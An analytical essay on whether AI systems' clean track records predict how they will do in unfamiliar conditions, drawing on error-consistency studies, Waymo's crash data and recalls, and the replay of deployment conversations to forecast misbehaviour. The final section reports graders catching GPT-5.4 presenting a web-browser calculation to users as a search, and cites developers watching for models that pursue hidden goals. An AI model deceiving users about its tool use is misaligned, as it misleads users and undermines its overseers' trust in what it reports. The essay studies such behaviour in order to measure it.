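This kind of evidence addresses the managers' problem more directly than another million orders would. If engineers found that the system compared each dose with the patient's weight, even when the drug name was unfamiliar, the managers would have a reason to expect its success to continue. Supporters of the difference-in-kind view would have to explain why the element they think AI lacks mattered on those orders.

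But Huang and colleagues assume that the right way to do the task stays the same when irrelevant details change. They also need at least a partial description of the model's method before they can check it. On a broad exam covering subjects from algebra to international law, they knew little about the method beyond how the model handled multiple-choice questions. There, the internal check had no clear advantage over the model's confidence.

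A new label design or a change of drug names might satisfy the assumption, but a shortage might not, because it can change which order is safe to approve. When the first-choice antibiotic has run out, a pharmacist may have to accept a second choice they would normally reject. A system that kept applying its old method could then pass the internal check and still leave a patient without treatment.

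## Comparisons of human, animal and machine errors

The managers' million orders contain no known serious error, so we can learn little from them about what kind of mind the system has. Two systems that get everything right look the same however they work, and only their errors can distinguish them. For example, confusing hydralazine with hydroxyzine is a recognizably human mistake because the names look alike, but a system that approved ten times the right dose because the order came in a new typeface would be making a mistake that pharmacists don't make.

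The managers therefore need some errors to compare the system with a pharmacist. A record with no serious failures may still contain minor ones, such as a duplicated vitamin, and near misses, such as a bad approval that the pharmacist caught. If nobody logged these, the managers can give the system and several pharmacists the same test orders, hard enough that everyone gets some wrong.

### Measuring whether two systems fail alike

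Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare people with neural networks. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between people who rate the same things. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the items:

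expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose the system and a pharmacist separately judge 100 dangerous orders, and each catches 80. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to catch 64 and both to miss 4, an agreement of 68%. The table shows how κ depends on how many orders both miss.

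| Dangerous orders both miss | Orders on which they agree | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

The two are equally accurate in every row, but the countersignature stops every order the system wrongly approves in the first row and none of them in the last.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate systems as the share of answers that one system would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A pharmacist who accepted the system's verdict on half the orders without thinking would produce a κ of about 0.5. The pharmacist therefore has to judge the test orders without seeing the system's answers, because otherwise a high κ might only show that people defer to the system.

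The formula also gives no useful comparison when a system has a perfect record. If neither system makes an error, expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. If only the AI is perfect, observed and expected agreement both equal the pharmacist's accuracy, so κ is zero however good the pharmacist is. Someone could mistake that zero for evidence that the two work differently.

A nearly perfect system causes a similar problem. If it catches 98 of the 100 dangerous orders and the pharmacist catches 80, κ can't exceed about 0.15, even if the pharmacist also misses both of the orders the system misses. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, but routine orders are far too easy to keep accuracy that low.

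Even a high κ wouldn't prove that two systems use the same method, since different methods can give the same answers, as in Roitblat's domino example. A low κ between equally accurate systems is more informative, because systems that use the same method should make errors on the same items.

### Distorted pictures

Most of this research uses pictures, because researchers can distort them until both people and models make mistakes. In one of the 2020 experiments, people and neural networks named the object in images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network for recognizing images.

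Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Its errors agreed much more with those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network (κ = 0.711), than with those of people (κ = 0.066).

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most sets, and training on more pictures helped more than changing the network's design. On 12 of the sets, however, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, they failed on more of the same pictures as people.

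Supporters of scaling can cite the five sets, while supporters of a difference in kind can cite the twelve. Klein and colleagues calculated the statistical uncertainty in these results and confirmed that people resemble each other more than models resemble people. But many of the differences between individual models were too small to distinguish from chance.

The people in the 2021 experiments saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time. The distortions may also have become familiar to models since then. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of internet pictures, which include plenty of blurred and grainy ones. They therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at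 each image.

The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one. Yet κ between people and models was only about 0 to 0.4, much as it had been for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had become more robust without becoming more human-like, probably by using clues that people ignore, such as the background.

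This fits neither view well. The models seem to work differently from people, but that difference didn't make them fail in conditions designed to be unfamiliar. Their success also didn't show that they had come to see as people do.

Error patterns can also change as conditions get stranger. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from the 2021 experiments and grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer type of network. On severely distorted images, the vision transformers' errors were more human-like, and on some distortions the convolutional networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's.

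Xu and colleagues also found that human accuracy varied less across types of distortion, while models did very well on some types and badly on others. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The models tested included early systems that link pictures with text, but not the leading systems of 2026. The result is still a warning for the managers, because a system that makes mistakes similar to the pharmacists' on slightly unusual orders may make quite different ones in a severe shortage.

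Newer models have improved at harder visual tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared scene descriptions written by models and people. Older models' descriptions were about as good as the lowest-ranked human ones on a standard collection of photographs, but significantly worse on a second collection. Newer models' descriptions matched the top-ranked human ones on both. This supports the claim that the performance gap is closing, but it doesn't show that the models' remaining errors are the same as people's.

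### Documents and everyday reasoning

The managers' system deals mainly with text, and the evidence on text is more mixed. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave people and AI agents questions to answer by searching collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but κ between people and the agents was only 0.06 to 0.24, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 between agents of similar ability.

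When people failed on questions the models answered, they had usually misunderstood what they read. When models failed on questions people answered, they were just as likely to have missed the right document as to have misunderstood what they read. Of the 86 questions that people got wrong, 24 were answered reliably by most models. The paper attributes these human errors to causes such as tiredness and overlooking a "not".

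*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found more similarity between people and language models. It gave both short everyday problems about cause and effect, then changed a single word in each so that the correct answer changed. People and models often failed in similar ways on the altered problems. Critics of AI have treated such failures as a sign that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning. If people fail in the same way, these failures can't be evidence of a difference in kind, unless the people were guessing or not paying attention, a possibility the paper considers.

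Models also fail in similar ways. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* found this for agents of similar ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that, in one large set of test results, two models from different companies gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

This matters if the managers consider replacing the pharmacist with a second AI system. The second system might have an excellent record and still approve many of the dangerous orders that the first one missed. A less accurate pharmacist could be the better safeguard if they made their mistakes on different orders.

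### How reliable people are

The difference-in-kind view assumes that natural minds do well where AI is supposed to fail. One argument for this is based on how rarely people make fatal mistakes. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong post, notes that the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The post compares this with a text-generating model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had made about 99.997% reliable, or roughly one failure in 33,000.

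alyssavance calls the figures rough, and uses them to argue that AI tests measure average performance, whereas driving depends on performance in the worst cases. Several readers objected that the calculation doesn't measure the reliability of human decisions. A commenter called ArthurB pointed out that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with another one.

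Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver makes one bad decision every 100 miles, or one in every 10,000 decisions. If all but one in a million of these cause no death, because the driver corrects the mistake, someone else brakes, or the car's structure absorbs the impact, the result is one death per 100 million miles. A driver who made a millionth as many bad decisions, or one in ten billion, would have the same death rate if every one were fatal, so only near misses could distinguish the two.

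Other readers credited human reliability partly to the surroundings people work in. One mentioned the engineers who designed the roads and vehicles. Another, dadadarren, suggested that everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make, so replacing a person with an AI without changing the job would cause problems even if the AI made no more mistakes. A third noted that surgery was much deadlier before people spent many years improving its tools, procedures and training. A commenter replied that if people can use this accumulated knowledge and AI can't, people are still the more reliable workers.

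That reply is reasonable for someone deciding whom to employ. But as evidence about minds, the human driving record has much the same weakness as the million medication orders. It mostly covers familiar conditions, and it reflects many safeguards as well as the driver's performance, so it can't show that people are reliable when conditions are new and the safeguards are gone.

A commenter, Ivan Vendrov, gave a better reason for confidence in people. He thought models might already be better than people at classifying images at a glance, but that people avoid disaster by acting cautiously when confused. For example, a driver who sees something inexplicable ahead slows down without knowing what it is. The managers could test for this caution directly by including orders that make no sense and checking whether the system stops and asks.

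### Natural minds in unfamiliar conditions

Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that chimpanzees can invent solutions to unfamiliar problems and that crows and their relatives may solve problems about as well. They add that animals seem to develop new techniques gradually, by trial and error, which works only if the early errors aren't fatal.

Animals can also fail badly when their surroundings change. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when an animal follows a cue that used to lead to something good but now leads to harm. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea, but where there are street lights it may be the road. In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembled a female's back.

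These traps work much like the spurious correlations that mislead image models. The turtle relies on brightness as a wildlife-camera model might rely on daylight, and both clues work until conditions change. Some supporters of the difference-in-kind view think AI needs a body and a life to lose in order to be cautious, but the turtle has both and still makes the mistake. Turtles' clean record over millions of years on unlit beaches would not have predicted what happened after someone built a road.

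People can often see through such traps, but they have trouble with surprise. In an experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots had to practise regularly. The pilots responded well and in much the same way when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. Routine tests had overstated how well they would handle the same events in flight.

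The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how serious such a failure can be. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not regain control before the aircraft hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died.

These cases show that people and animals can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, though not that they are as fragile as AI, since the cases are striking failures that people remember. So if the managers rehearse a shortage, they should test pharmacists in it too, without telling them what is coming. Otherwise the pharmacists would have the same advantage the pilots had in routine training.

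Baldi and Segerie argue that natural intelligence is unsafe, citing wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. Most of these harms come from people who did what they intended, so they are little evidence about whether natural or artificial intelligence copes better with novelty. In a comment on the driving estimate, gwern similarly asked whether suicides and deliberate crashes should count against human reliability, and alyssavance replied that murder resembles bad goals in an AI more than error.

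Baldi and Segerie also acknowledge that their comparison has limits, one of which is that engineers can copy an AI system quickly and exactly. This changes the consequences of an error even when a person would have made the same one. A pharmacist who mishandles a shortage endangers the patients on a few wards, but if a hospital group uses identical copies of one system, the same mistake could reach every ward on the same morning.

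### Puzzles that nobody has practised

ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test of skill acquisition, is meant to measure how systems handle novelty. It puts the solver in a small game-like environment without instructions, rather than showing examples of a rule. The solver has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is by experimenting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, humans can solve every environment.

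When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, at 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information a model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use when comparing models.

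Anyone who took the March scores as proof of a permanent lack was wrong, or at least has to explain what was still lacking in September. The rise also supports Agüera y Arcas's complaint that sceptics cite failures that soon disappear. But it doesn't show that a larger model was enough. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 percentage points with the same model, so part of the earlier shortfall came from how the surrounding software managed information.

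Models may also have become more familiar with this type of puzzle, even if the particular environments were new to them. In the picture experiments, when Li and colleagues trained a model on examples of their distortions, its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. The training used different pictures from the test, so the model hadn't memorized the answers, but it had become familiar with the distortions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores alone don't show whether models improved in this way or became better at dealing with new situations in general.

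A designed puzzle also leaves out much of what makes real novelty dangerous. It has a solution, and the solver knows from the start that there is something to work out. Wrong moves hurt nobody, so exploring is a good strategy. The human result is weak evidence of how people handle novelty elsewhere, because a test made of puzzles that people can solve won't show where they fail.

In a drug shortage, orders would arrive in the usual format, and the system would have to detect for itself that the old patterns no longer held. It couldn't learn which substitutions were safe by trying them on patients. For some orders, the only safe response would be to leave the decision to a pharmacist, so a system that had learned to keep trying until it solved the puzzle might do worse than one that gave up.

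## Driverless taxis: a long record and its unusual failures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Few AI systems have acted in the physical world for so long with so much public data about the results. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

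The record is good but not clean. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. But the cars have also driven into floodwater, past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways. Unlike the hospital's million orders, this record contains known failures that people can examine.

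### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's researchers calculate a human crash rate for comparison. They use police reports to count the passenger vehicles that crashed in the areas where the taxis operate, then divide by the miles people drove there. They leave out freeways, where the taxis had driven relatively little. Crash rates vary within a city, so the researchers give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most.

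They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Usually only one vehicle in a taxi's crash belongs to the fleet, so comparing the fleet's rate with one crash in 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that federal regulators require, which cover even minor contact, and it includes crashes that other people caused.

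| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The taxis had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, when they would have had about 58 at the human rate. Chance can hardly explain a gap this large, even though three is a small number. If the human rate is accurate, we can be 95% confident that the taxis' underlying rate is more than 85% lower.

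The human rate is harder to measure. US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so it understates how safely a natural mind can drive. To calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and that figure isn't readily available.

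Three papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* set out the method and the human rates, and reviewers from outside the company checked them before publication. The most recent covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the total distance driven by June 2026. Waymo applies the same method to the newer miles and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Quartz reports that critics still want more independent evaluations because Waymo and its research partners produced much of the evidence.

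The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Besides leaving out some roads, these figures come from cities that get hardly any snow, and the method doesn't adjust for the time of day. The figures also cover only crashes. If a taxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the violation isn't counted as a failure, even though the miles driven are included.

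### The mileage test for deaths

The 275 million miles without a death that Bishop and colleagues quote come from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At exactly that rate, a fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over n miles when

exp(−n × 1.09 / 100,000,000) = 0.05

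n ≈ 3.00 × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo's fleet of several thousand cars had come within four million miles of that total. The fleet was driving millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

However, the calculation assumes no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed the rider. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the American average counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death in the record, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

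The American average also covers rural highways and winter storms, but most of the taxis' miles were on city streets. A fair test would compare deaths on the same streets, as Waymo does for injuries. The company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough in its cities to detect a significant difference.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging system. Waymo combines the miles from all its hardware and software versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Most of the miles are recent, which helps, but each update still changes the context.

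### Safeguards behind the miles

Driverless miles are better evidence than the hospital's orders in one respect, because nobody in the car is ready to correct a mistake. Waymo's early tests did have safety drivers. In a 2020 study of its driving in Phoenix, Waymo counted 18 real collisions and minor contacts over about six million miles. It then simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, and found 29 more. By that estimate, the safety drivers prevented 62% of the 47 crashes, and counting only the real ones would have made the software look more than twice as safe as it was.

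The driverless taxis still have other safeguards. When a car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can request information from a person in a remote centre, and Waymo says this assistance has helped it expand safely. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The 271 million miles therefore show how the software performs with these safeguards, but not how it would drive on an unmapped mountain road without remote assistance.

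### Stopping correctly, then driving on

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its arm.

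BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and in December issued a recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo can often correct such a defect by sending new software to the cars. But the district reported at least five illegal passes after the November update, which was supposed to stop them.

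The problem continued into 2026. In November, the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

A Waymo made a similar mistake with a police officer on 8 May 2026. The car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies gives the most detailed account of the resulting recall, number 26E087, in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled the taxi to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

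Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Austin that month, which appears to be the same one. The taxi was travelling at 8 miles per hour, and an officer had directed the other car into the junction. Nobody was hurt, but both vehicles needed towing. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

Most drivers who see an officer disappear behind a lorry know that the officer is still there and that the instruction to stop still applies. Babies start searching for hidden toys before their first birthday. Of all Waymo's failures, this one looks most like the hidden deficiency that the difference-in-kind view predicts, because the taxi behaved like a competent driver until the officer was out of sight.

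But a missing rule could produce the same behaviour as a missing concept. The software might keep track of hidden pedestrians and still treat an officer's signal as expired once the officer is out of view. An engineer could correct that with a rule that an instruction to stop lasts until someone cancels it. Waymo could test the updated cars on cases the update wasn't designed for, such as a road worker whose stop sign disappears behind a bus. The results would suggest whether the cars now handle hidden instructions in general or only the case Waymo knew about.

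The school bus failures are weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because people make the same mistake. School transport officials estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. Supporters of a difference in kind would have to show that attentive people illegally pass stopped buses less often, per bus they meet, than Waymo's cars do.

### Floods and closed lanes

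On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross, and slow down without stopping.

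Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A letter from NHTSA describes an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps, which every affected car had received by the day of the accident. The company was still working on a permanent remedy. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Texas and Georgia because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. People often drive into floodwater too, and some drown, so this failure doesn't clearly separate the software from a human driver.

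The freeway failures show more clearly how a fault can return after a repair. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the following history of what happened in the spring:

- On 11 April 2026, one taxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone.
- On 19 April, five more taxis in Phoenix did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures.
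- On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The filing attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A passenger in San Francisco told CBS News that his taxi sped up that month after passing construction signs and lights.

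Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and changed their software so that they would recognize construction zones better and slow down when they detected a possible one. It started installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

The incidents in the next freeway recall, number 26E086, began on 1 October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between then and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. If no taxi had entered a closed lane during the summer, anyone who saw those three clean months in September could reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked.

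California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the driverless service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because taxis had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department also cited a taxi that tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers adds that this taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy for the 4,488 cars in the recall.

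None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury, so their record would look clean to anyone who counted only injuries. The regulator acted because of the near misses.

Supporters of scaling can argue that the taxis stayed safe even after entering the wrong lanes, perhaps because they still avoided the workers and vehicles they could see. But 11 incidents are too few to establish much. Even if the incidents were independent, they would be compatible with a collision in up to about one entry in four, at 95% confidence. They were probably not independent, since three taxis entered the same closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Calculating the failure rate would also require the number of closed lanes the taxis met and avoided.

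### One fault in thousands of cars

The recalls covered all or a large part of the fleet because the cars run the same software. In its June filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled cars had the defect.

Shared software can limit how much a long record shows. Suppose 100 cars pass each of 50 road closures, and cars wrongly enter closures 1% of the time on average. If human drivers make these mistakes independently, we would expect about 50 wrong entries, and a clean record would be practically impossible. Now suppose the cars run identical software that misreads one closure in a hundred, so that all 100 cars wrongly enter any closure it misreads. The average failure rate is the same, but there is about a 60% chance that the software misreads none of the 50 closures. A clean record of 5,000 passes would therefore be strong evidence that the human drivers were better than assumed,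 but only weak evidence that the software was.

Real fleets fall in between. Badly placed cones can confuse many people on the same night, and identical cars may behave differently because they approach from different lanes. Still, seven taxis entering construction lanes in one area on one day suggests that one weakness caused several of the failures.

Waymo's cars also reacted together when much of San Francisco lost power. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a blackout in December 2025 disabled traffic signals and that Waymos blocked junctions. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at junctions, in a filing with the state's utilities commission (CPUC) about what seems to have been the same outage. In more than 96% of the stops, the taxi eventually continued by itself, and staff retrieved the rest.

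One of the LessWrong commenters credited human drivers with the caution to stop when confused. One driver who does this at a dark traffic light causes a small delay, but hundreds of taxis stopping at once can block the streets that fire engines need. A test of a single car would show sensible behaviour and miss this danger.

Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car at once. Waymo installed the June repair on every affected car within two weeks, and no government could correct a fault in human drivers that way. The school bus and freeway failures show the limits of this advantage, because a repair that works only in some conditions leaves every car with the same weakness.

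### How far the record supports either view

Supporters of scaling can point to the range of hazards the taxis handled without serious harm. Waymo expected 404 injury crashes at junctions at the human rate and recorded 15. It expected 93 injury crashes with pedestrians and recorded seven. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury instead of 169, though the 88 include crashes in which someone else hit a stationary taxi.

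Even some of the injuries suggest competent driving. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the taxi braked from 17 miles per hour to less than six before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo claims that an attentive human would have hit the child harder, but federal investigators were still examining the crash in November.

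Waymo argues that its taxis have driven for hundreds of human lifetimes on roads and in simulation, so they regularly encounter difficult events, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. The company says its crash rate couldn't be so low if the taxis handled these events badly. This is a good argument that the taxis handle events they encounter regularly, but it is weaker for events that are still rare after hundreds of lifetimes, because the system is less familiar with them. The record must contain some of these rare events, and Waymo could strengthen its case by counting them and reporting how the taxis behaved.

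Several failures involved things people usually find easy, which is the most important fact for the difference-in-kind view. Rivers lists obeying a police officer's instruction to stop and not overtaking on the shoulder as things human drivers do fairly reliably. A system that avoids 95% of serious crashes but loses track of an officer behind a lorry has a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from a human driver, rather than simply being better or worse. The image models in the error-consistency experiments also differed from people in this way.

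That pattern doesn't support the stronger claim that AI will generally fail in unfamiliar conditions. Serious harm stayed rare while the taxis met many kinds of traffic, and people reported these failures because they were striking. The repeated failures after repairs are more worrying for supporters of scaling, who would expect growing general competence to carry over from one construction zone to the next.

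The record is only indirect evidence about the scaling view, because Waymo's service combines many parts. The cars have several types of sensor and detailed maps as well as trained models, and people decide where and in what weather the cars may drive. Several of the fixes did not require the software to understand anything new. After the flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits. After the spring freeway incidents, it changed the software, improved its information about planned closures, and gave remote assistants a larger role. In November, it stopped using freeways.

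The low injury rate therefore shows that a carefully engineered service can be safer than average human drivers on city streets. It doesn't show that larger models trained on more data are becoming more like human minds, and the failures don't show how such models would behave. Researchers could test that more directly by training a series of driving models on increasing amounts of data and running each one on a closed track, without maps or remote help. The tests would need to include hidden officers and strange road closures that none of the models had seen in training.

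## Language-model agents: deployment records and the incidents of 2026

A driverless taxi that hits something usually leaves a damaged car and a report to a regulator, but a chatbot's harmful answer may leave only the conversation, and the user may be the only person who reads it. The companies behind popular language models have records of billions of exchanges, but people have checked very few of them. Other AI models do much of the checking, so a failure counts only if it is in the sample checked and the checking model recognizes it.

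Language models also work as agents that run programs and edit files, taking hundreds of steps on a single task. A long transcript can contain a bad step and still end with the right answer, and a user who sees only the finished work has no reason to look for the bad step.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers can use the record of an old model to test a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in real use. After the release,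 it runs the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations that took place with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents, users who had not let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the actual rates.

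OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this to the user as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

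The method also worked, though less well, on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. People's requests had presumably changed since then, so this is some evidence that failure rates carry over when conditions change moderately. Williams and colleagues warn that the forecasts may not hold after a sudden change in what models are able to do.

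They also tried a much simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better overall. It did better when frequencies changed, and was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The hospital managers could use replay when their supplier replaces the AI model. Running the old orders through the new version would show whether it handles them differently, which the old version's clean record can't show.

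According to OpenAI, replaying old conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Forecasting from small samples, as Jones and colleagues did, might make it possible to estimate rarer failures. But if a failure becomes possible only when a model gets a new tool, replaying old conversations may not trigger it.

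Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the world they act on. An unreleased model that repeated an old task on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model could consult aids such as the original session, the code and a collection of earlier tool responses, another model could no longer tell the imitated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had no such help.

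### What developers infer from earlier models

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its Claude models will cause serious harm on their own. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from Claude Opus 4's use after release, because it wanted an analysis it could also apply to later models. In February 2026, it explicitly included deployment history in its case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

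Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to consistently pursue dangerous goals of its own. People had used its earlier models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, and if any of those models had pursued such goals, Anthropic wrote, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs indicating this". It had seen none, and concluded that its way of training models tends not to produce such goals. It extended this conclusion to Opus 4.6 because the model resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability.

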